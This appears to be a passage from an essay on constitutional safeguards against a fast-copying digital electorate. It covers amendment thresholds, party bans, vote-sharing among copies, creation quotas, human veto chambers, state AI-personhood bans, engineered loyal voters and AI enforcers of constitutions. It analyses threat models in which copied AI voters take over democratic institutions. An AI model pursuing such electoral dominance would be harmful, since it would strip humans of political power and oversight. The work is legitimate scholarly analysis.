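A four-year wait might also feel much longer to digital voters than to human ones. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human brains if they had enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, four years would feel like 4,000. Mugabe's government waited seven years for the white seats to lose their protection, but he could expect to live to see it happen. Bostrom and Shulman also worry that if revolutions and expropriations happened as often in digital time as they have in human history, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them to die of old age. National constitutions have lasted 17 years on average, and a mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience 17 years in about six days.

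Drafting matters too, since El Salvador's rule required almost no wait between the votes. Article V of the US Constitution avoided that problem by naming a date, a method that works equally well for good and bad causes. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, an essay in the California Law Review, recounts that Article V barred any amendment before 1808 to two clauses, one protecting the import of enslaved people and the other governing direct taxes. Nobody amended either clause before then, although the US population was growing quickly.

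No majority is large enough to lawfully amend an eternity clause, but the clause protects only as long as judges enforce it, and judges' terms are also fixed in years. In Germany, a new majority would typically need nine to twelve years to fill the four seats that the Bundestag elects in a senate of the Constitutional Court, which is a long time compared with an electorate that doubles in months. But two thirds of both chambers could amend the rules on the number of judges and their terms, and a united bloc could have the votes for that soon after winning its first simple majority. The judges would have to annul that amendment before they could protect anything else.

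### Thresholds that count states

Some constitutions require an amendment to win support across regions as well as among people. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two thirds of each house of Congress and then the approval of 38 of the 50 states, so thirteen states can block it. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* counts about 12,000 proposals and 27 amendments, but notes that the country adopted four amendments in less than a decade in the early twentieth century under the same rules. It argues that amendment becomes hard when the parties are divided, and the formula for *c* and *h* shows the same pattern.

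The number of digital voters needed to ratify a US constitutional amendment would depend on where they could register. If they could choose freely, they could register only in the 38 states needed for ratification, where they would need as many votes as the humans. With fifty equally populous states, that would take 0.76 digital voters per human nationwide, whereas winning three quarters of all votes would take three. The real figure would be lower because they could concentrate on small states. At the 2020 census, the 38 least populous states had only about 40% of the population, so about 0.4 digital voters per human might be enough.

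Congress would be the harder part, but only slightly. House districts have roughly equal populations, so winning two thirds of the seats would take about 0.67 digital voters per human nationally, spread across the right districts. A bloc that was still a minority of the national electorate could then control enough of the House and of the states to amend the constitution. Even the divided electorate from the earlier example, with 70% of digital voters and 30% of humans in favour, could pass an amendment with the same numbers, because it would need only a simple majority in each of those districts and states. Under a two-thirds rule for the whole electorate, it would need eleven digital voters per human.

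The Senate would delay a constitutional amendment however fast the electorate grew. Voters elect only about a third of its members every two years, so a party with no senators would need at least two elections to win 67 of the 100 seats.

Suppose instead that digital voters had to register where their hardware was. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Sites in Tennessee, Indiana, Georgia and Ohio are among those that have held the record. Millions of extra voters in Tennessee would carry that state with votes to spare but have no effect elsewhere, so thirteen states without large data centres could block amendments indefinitely. Under this assumption, a territorial threshold becomes one of the strongest defences because it counts states rather than voters.

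It would not be hard to get round, though. Copying a mind to another state means sending a file, and a company that wanted influence could build a modest data centre in each of 38 states. Building them would take time and require local permits, so it would at least be slower than copying and easier for humans to notice. A digital mind could also run partly in one state and partly in another, and officials would then have to decide where it lives. A majority in Congress can also admit new states by ordinary law, which carries the same risk as South Africa's power to enlarge its Senate.

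### Banning a digital party

A party ban has to come before the party wins power, and court cases are slow. Suppose a digital party with a six-month doubling time had 1.3% of the vote when its case began, as Germany's NPD did in 2013. By the judgment, three years and one month later, it would have had 49%. If the case had lasted as long as the one against the Communist Party, it would have had about 90%. Only a case as quick as the eleven-month one against the Socialist Reich Party would have ended while the party was still small, at 4.5%.

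Judges could consider a party's growth rate as well as its size. A doubling time of six months is arguably better evidence that a party could succeed than the four-year poll projection the European Court of Human Rights accepted in the Welfare case. A digital party might therefore meet Germany's potentiality condition while it still had 1% of the vote.

The party's aims are the greater obstacle to a ban. Loewenstein's argument does not justify banning a digital party that keeps holding free elections, and neither do the German and Strasbourg tests if the party also obeys the courts. The party could even promise to respect every eternity clause in force. Turkey's ban on anti-secular parties shows that a constitution can protect something more specific, so a country could in principle forbid parties that oppose human property rights. But that would ban an ordinary economic policy and be hard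 to distinguish from outlawing socialism.

A ban would become possible if the party wanted unequal citizenship, as the NPD did. A digital party that wanted to disenfranchise humans could be banned on this ground. A human party that wanted to take the vote away from digital citizens could perhaps be banned too, if judges held that digital minds have dignity. Once digital minds were citizens, human parties might well alarm the courts more than digital ones.

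Lawyers could also argue that creating voters to win elections is itself an attack on democracy, whatever the party means to do afterwards. This argument has some force, since each copy reduces the weight of every other vote. The party would answer that each copy is a citizen with the same rights as anyone else, that its parents broke no law by creating it, and that no court has ever dissolved a human party because its supporters had large families. If copying is legal and copies may vote, the party seems to have the stronger argument.

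Identical copies might not need a party. Human parties exist partly to get people with different views to act together, but copies with the same motives could coordinate without meeting. They could stand as independents, or offer their votes to whichever existing party promised them the most. A court's power to dissolve an organisation and forbid its successors would be of little use against copies that had barely organised.

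Bostrom and Shulman suggest instead limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced AI copies, to make such copying less attractive. The authorities would then have to prove only how the voters came to exist, not what they or their party wanted. But this works only if the law already restricts copying and a digital majority cannot repeal that law once in power.

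## Entrenching who may vote, and the case against it

A law that limits the political power of copies must be passed before the copies have a majority, and that majority must be unable to repeal it. Such a law governs who may vote and how the number of copies grows, which none of the four defences addresses. Several proposals of this kind exist, but they are harder to defend than a two-thirds rule because each takes away part of someone's vote or their freedom to reproduce.

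### Calo's choice between copying and voting

*Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) presents a thought experiment called the "Copy or Vote Paradox". A machine announces that it is self-aware, and nobody can discredit the claim. It has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, a 1942 case in which the US Supreme Court called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man", and it claims the right to copy itself, the only way it knows to reproduce. Its copies ask to count towards representation in Congress, and eventually to vote. Calo thinks that giving both rights to a being that can copy itself indefinitely would overwhelm the system of government, and asks which one the state should take away.

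Calo did not expect machines to approach human intelligence in the foreseeable future. He meant the example to show how much scholars leave out when they discuss questions about conscious machines one at a time.

Counting copies as people could matter even if they never won the vote. The US Constitution divides seats in the House of Representatives among the states by counting people, not voters. If copies counted as people, a state full of data centres would gain seats, and its human voters would choose who filled them. Before the Civil War, slave states gained seats this way from enslaved people, who could not vote but each counted as three fifths of a person.

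The choice is less stark than Calo makes it, because a state can limit a right without abolishing it. *Skinner* struck down a law for sterilising certain repeat offenders. The ruling protected people from losing the ability to have any children, but it did not establish a right to have an unlimited number.

### One vote for a mind and its copies

Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". They suggest that anyone who makes exact duplicates might have to share one vote with them.

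Under this rule, if a mind made 999 copies of itself, it and each copy would have a thousandth of a vote. Copying would not increase the group's total vote, so it could not create a majority to repeal the rule. A supermajority threshold alone lacks this advantage, because if each copy had a full vote, enough copies could meet the threshold.

Deciding who counts as a copy is difficult. Wright asks in *The Constitutional Rights of Advanced Robots (and of Human Beings)* whether it would matter if the copies had reprogrammed themselves based on their own experiences. After twenty years apart, two copies might have no more in common than two siblings, yet each would still have half a vote. If the law gave copies full votes once they differed enough, owners would make them differ as soon as possible. But if it never did, a mind would lose voting power whenever one of its relatives made a copy.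 A thief could steal a mind, make 999 copies with different politics, and leave the victim with a thousandth of a vote.

The rule also doesn't cover minds that are similar but not copies, such as a thousand minds that a company could train separately and give the same aims. Companies have no vote of their own to share, so the law would also need to settle how many votes a company's first mind gets.

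In *Robotic personhood and its potential impact to democracy*, Szentgáli-Tóth proposes sorting AI systems into five classes by their autonomy, consciousness, memory and other humanlike capacities, and allowing only the highest one or two classes to vote. Szentgáli-Tóth opposes votes for any existing system and warns that political parties would compete to build voters. But a test of these capacities would do little to prevent that, because every exact copy of a system that passed would also pass. Szentgáli-Tóth acknowledges that human voters do not have to pass any such test.

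### Limits on creating minds

Shulman and Bostrom also imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor. They think societies would soon restrict reproduction, because otherwise a few irresponsible parents could bankrupt the welfare system. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to cover each child's needs, or apply for a permit under a quota. If humans would accept such rules for themselves, it may be fair to apply them to digital minds.

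If digital voters started at 1% of the electorate and doubled every six months, they would match the human voters in 3.3 years. Even a generous quota that let them grow by 20% a year would extend that to 25 years, and a 5% quota would extend it to 94.

Enforcing a quota would require close surveillance. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a digital mind, including privately owned computers. They suggest a digital inspector with full access to a machine. It would report whether it had found a crime and then discard its memories, so the owner's other secrets would stay private. They also note that encryption could make some things easier to hide. A national quota would not limit production abroad, so the country would also need to control the immigration of digital minds, which can arrive as files.

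Whoever set the quota would have a great deal of power. A government that expected new minds to support it could raise the limit before an election, much as Strijdom enlarged South Africa's Senate. A quota on creation also wouldn't limit the number of minds that already existed when they got the vote. The state could instead limit how many minds joined the electoral roll each year, but then most of them would live for years under laws they had no say in, like the residents whom New Caledonia's closed roll excludes.

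### A chamber or veto for humans

Another design would let everyone vote for one chamber of parliament and only humans vote for a second. The human chamber would have to approve constitutional amendments, or perhaps every law on certain subjects. Digital voters would not gain seats in that chamber, however quickly their numbers grew.

The constitution would have to require the human chamber's consent to any change in its own powers, membership or electorate. It would also have to define who counts as human. If people who had their brains emulated kept their votes, their copies would claim votes too. If emulated people lost their votes, some people would have to choose between voting and surviving a fatal illness. A digital majority with most of the country's wealth would also have plenty to offer the few hundred human politicians who held the veto in return for their consent.

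Human precedents for separate chambers are discouraging. South Africa's 1983 constitution created one chamber each for white, Coloured and Indian voters and none for the Black majority, and the white chamber had more members than the other two combined. Bosnia and Herzegovina's 1995 constitution, part of the agreement that ended the Bosnian war, reserves the upper house for five Bosniaks, five Croats and five Serbs. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that this arrangement had helped restore peace but ruled that excluding a Roma and a Jewish citizen from standing for election was discrimination.

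A narrow human veto would be easier to defend than a general one. If humans were 1% of the population, it would be hard to justify letting them block a new power station that the other 99% needed to stay alive. A veto limited to laws that threatened human subsistence would affect digital minds much less.

### Weighting votes by similarity

Instead of tracing who copied whom, the state could give less weight to voters who closely resemble many others. Suppose that a group has *n* members and that any two of them have similarity *s*, on a scale from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. One simple rule divides each member's vote by the sum of that member's similarities to everyone in the group, including itself. The whole group then has this many votes:

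*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*s*)

As *n* grows, the total approaches 1/*s*. A million identical copies would share one vote. A million minds with a similarity of 0.5 would share two votes, and with a similarity of 0.01 they would share about a hundred. The rule would also cover minds that a company had trained separately with the same aims.

The formula is easy to cheat. An owner could give each copy a different favourite colour, accent and taste in music without changing its politics, and so reduce *s* until the group had as many votes as the owner wanted. Humans resemble one another too. If the average similarity between two people were only 0.001, a nation of 100 million would have about a thousand votes. The formula would have to ignore low levels of similarity, and whoever chose the cut-off would decide how many votes humans had. A formula that measured only political opinions would be harder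 to cheat, but officials would need to know everyone's opinions, and any party whose supporters agreed with one another would lose votes.

### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have taken a simpler approach and passed laws declaring that no AI can be a legal person. Szentgáli-Tóth notes that, under current legal doctrine, only legal persons who are also citizens can vote, so these laws indirectly bar AIs from voting.

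The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine state legislatures that had introduced or enacted laws denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. In September, Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat in Kentucky's House, proposed another. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that her bill would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

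| State | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since 1 July 2022 |
| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Enacted in 2024 |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House by 94 votes to 2, March 2026 |
| Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington, Missouri | Bills pending, June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Bill announced, September 2026 |

Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* lists an Idaho law, section 5-346 of the state code, that prohibits granting personhood to AI. Utah and North Dakota have similar laws. These laws have little to do with elections. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, mentioned people who want to marry their AI companions and said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*.

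The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further and declare AI systems "nonsentient". Its definition of AI begins with any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which seems to include an emulated human brain. A legislature can decide who may own property or sue, but declaring a system nonsentient would not change whether it is conscious.

The Regulatory Review objects that every such law closes the question permanently, although Anthropic, an AI company, calls the moral status of its own model deeply uncertain. Objecting to such an early decision is reasonable, but "permanently" is too strong, because these are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal by a simple majority in each house, usually with the governor's signature. Digital minds could not vote for repeal while the laws kept them off the roll, but their owners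 could lobby for it, and human voters might come to support it.

A state law also binds only that state. The US Constitution leaves most voter qualifications to the states, and anyone who may vote for the larger house of a state's legislature may also vote for members of Congress. A state that enfranchised digital minds could therefore let them vote in national elections, unless Congress or the courts intervened. The Supreme Court could also override the statutes by holding that digital minds are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees every person the equal protection of the laws.

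### Voters designed to protect humans

As an alternative to keeping digital minds out of the majority, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that live very well, want humans to keep certain rights, and design later generations to want the same.

The arrangement might take very little from those minds. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds that benefit far more from each unit, and giving 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. The third option would produce almost as much total welfare as the second. It could also be more than 90% as good for humans as the first, because an economy run by digital minds would be much richer than today's. They point out that most people already accept the cost of protecting some minorities, such as the elderly, the disabled and the British royal family.

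The supermajority would have to keep up with everyone else's copying, though. Suppose that 90% of digital voters support the arrangement and double in number every seven months, while the other 10% oppose it and double every six. The supporters would lose their majority after about eleven years. Within fifteen years, they would make up less than a third of digital voters and could no longer block an amendment that requires a two-thirds vote by themselves. Bostrom and Shulman warn in general terms that, without regulation, whatever reproduces fastest in the short run will override the values of existing electorates. Designing loyal voters therefore does not remove the need to limit copying.

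Engineering consent also faces an ethical objection. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to editing sperm and egg cells to give children particular political dispositions, which many people would find wrong even if the children grew up content. They reply that parents can leave a child's natural default alone, but a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences and may as well choose ones with good consequences. They add that a child might suffer if the engineered dispositions conflicted with deeper inclinations, whereas designers might be able to build a digital mind without such conflicts.

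These replies answer the worry that the digital minds would suffer, but they do less to answer the worry about elections. If a company that makes a million voters to support its tax policy is stuffing the ballot, a government that makes a million voters to support human property rights seems to be doing the same. Bostrom and Shulman say that informed consent does not reliably protect AI interests when someone has engineered that consent. They add that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Their condition that the minds live well is therefore essential, and someone other than the minds' designers would have to check that it is met.

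### AI systems that enforce a constitution

Bostrom and Shulman also discuss "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce agreements. Such a system could enforce a constitution as well as a treaty. Exact copying would keep every enforcer committed to the same rules, so a new government could not wait for the old judges to retire and then replace them with its friends. For many purposes, the enforcer would need at least human-level intelligence.

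Two sides that distrust each other could build the enforcer together and make its workings transparent to both. This fails if one side can hide a flaw from the other. Alternatively, the less skilled side could design it and the more skilled side could inspect it, but the less skilled side may be unable to build anything good enough. Humans negotiating with much more capable digital minds could face both problems, so they would do better to build the enforcer before digital minds outclass them.

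An enforcer that worked perfectly could be worse than one that failed, because it could make a bad rule permanent. If the states had ratified the Corwin Amendment of 1861 and an incorruptible machine had enforced it, Congress could never have abolished slavery. Bostrom and Shulman say that copied enforcers could make tyrannical rule permanent, as well as minority rights and the renunciation of war. They advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially changes that remove the will to reverse them.

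Constitutions also need interpreting. Germany's judges disagreed about whether secret surveillance violated human dignity, and India's found a limit on amendments that the drafters had not written down. A machine that had to apply the constitution as people understood it in one year could not correct that year's mistakes. If it could revise its interpretation, its supervisors would have to trust its judgement, much as they now trust judges. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to jointly supervise any autonomous AI security force. The groups could also set an expiry date, after which the force would stop operating unless they renewed it.

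### The dead hand and the living majority

The worry about permanent mistakes is older than AI. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in September 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and that each generation must be free to make its own laws. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution should expire after that long. This argument became known as the dead-hand objection. If a digital electorate doubled every six months, newcomers would make up half the voters after the first six. By Jefferson's reasoning, they would then have as good a claim to start again as a new human generation has after nineteen years.

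In *Necrocracy or Democracy?*, Roznai accepts that unamendable rules strengthen past generations' hold over the living and may encourage people to resort to revolution. But he replies that the people keep their constituent power, the power to make a new constitution. This is a fairly good answer to Jefferson, since the living can still replace the constitution. But the more freely they can do so, the less unamendable rules protect a permanent minority.

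The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to entrenchment even while the people who enacted it are alive. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argues that people disagree in good faith about what rights require, and that majority voting gives each person's view equal weight. A two-thirds rule does not, because one vote against a change counts as much as two votes for it. Defenders of constitutions often compare entrenchment to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Waldron replies that entrenchment more often means one side in a disagreement binding the other, and seldom a society binding itself against a known weakness.

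Humans who entrenched their property rights before enfranchising digital minds would fit that description well. But Waldron assumes that nobody can manufacture voters. A rule that stopped one owner from casting a million votes through copies would serve his principle that each person's view has equal weight. If each copy is a separate person with its own view, though, the same principle supports letting the copies vote. Majority voting cannot settle whether they are separate people, since someone must first decide who votes on the question.

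Hohnerlein's *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* takes a middle position. Simple majorities matter because a minority can later become the majority and change the law, so entrenchment needs a special justification. A popular vote for the constitution is not enough, because ordinary laws have democratic support too. The need to make majority decisions acceptable to everyone can justify entrenchment. Hohnerlein therefore finds it easier to defend entrenching democratic procedures and individual rights than economic policies or cultural traditions.

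On this view, a guaranteed minimum income for humans would be easier to justify than a ban on taxing their land. The argument about changing majorities also supports some protection for humans, because they might have no realistic chance of winning a majority again.

### Exclusion by kind

The most serious charge against these rules is that they repeat the exclusion of human groups by race. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. They test proposed rules against the premise that beings with the same functions and conscious experience have equal moral status. Bostrom had set out this premise with Eliezer Yudkowsky as two principles. The Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination covers beings that differ only in their substrate, the material that implements them, and the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination covers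 beings that differ only in how they came into existence.

A law that denied the vote to every digital mind would be hardest to defend in the case of an accurate emulation of a human brain, which might differ from a human voter only in substrate. An AI with quite different experiences and abilities falls outside the strict wording of both principles. It might still have the same moral status as a human, or a higher one, but that would need a separate argument. Digital minds could also vary so widely that a single rule for all of them would be crude.

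One reply is that digital minds do not need votes because humans who use them or depend on them will look after their interests. Wright points out that opponents of women's suffrage argued in much the same way. That was a bad argument, and it is no better when applied to digital minds, because an AI company's interest in low running costs can conflict with their interests.

Another reply is that a constitution could prevent anyone from gaining voting power by duplicating a mind, whether that mind is biological or digital. The rule would not affect humans today, but it would bind them if they ever learned to copy themselves. This is much better than a ban on digital voters, because it depends on what a being can do instead of what it is made of.

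However, a rule worded the same for everyone can still treat groups unequally. The Cape's property and literacy tests applied to men of every race but kept out far more Black men than white men. A copying rule would affect almost only digital minds, for whom copying may be the only way to have descendants. It also seems to conflict with the ontogeny principle, since a mind made by copying would get a fraction of a vote while an otherwise identical mind made another way would get a whole one.

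Bostrom and Shulman answer that strong practical reasons can justify treating beings of equal moral status differently under the law. They compare limits on an AI's freedom to reproduce with campaign finance laws, which restrict how billionaires can use their freedom of speech. The comparison works for the mind that decides to make copies, but less well for the copies, which had no part in the decision and may have lives and interests of their own.

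A rule that changed over time would treat copies better. New copies could share a vote with their original at first, then gain their own after some years of independent life, much as children gain the vote at eighteen. Wright notes that a fixed age is a poor measure of an AI's competence, because an AI might be most capable soon after its creation and then become obsolete. But the waiting period would also stop anyone from making new voters for the next election. Copies willing to wait could still become a majority later, so the state would also need to limit how many anyone could make.

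### Restricting people for what they do

Militant democracy restricts political rights to protect a constitution, as would a law keeping digital minds off the electoral roll, but it restricts people because of what they are trying to do. Members of a banned party can take part in politics again if they leave it and give up its aims, whereas a digital mind cannot become biological to gain the vote. The law would also exclude digital minds that support democracy and human rights.

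In *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014), the political theorist Alexander Kirshner argues that even real enemies of democracy keep a legitimate claim to take part in politics. He would let the state restrict them only to stop them from violating other people's right to participate, not to create a better society. He holds that even justified restrictions wrong the people they exclude to some extent, so the defenders of democracy remain responsible for that wrong and should aim to bring everyone back into politics.

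Excluding all digital minds in advance would breach each of these limits. The digital minds would have threatened nobody's vote, they could do nothing to end the exclusion, and the state would have no plan to readmit them. Fear of being outnumbered gave white South Africans no right to remove other voters, though they also argued that they had to do so to protect themselves from a future majority.

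Kirshner's limits might allow action against someone who mass-produced voters to take over an election, because each extra vote would reduce the weight of everyone else's. The action would naturally target the producer. A court could fine the producer, seize its hardware budget or forbid further copying without judging what the copies believed. The court would still have to decide what to do about a million new citizens who had done nothing wrong. Letting them vote at once would give the producer the result it wanted, while barring them for life would penalise them for someone else's offence. Suspending their votes for one or two elections would fit Kirshner's limits better than either option, provided that the producer could not make another million in the meantime.
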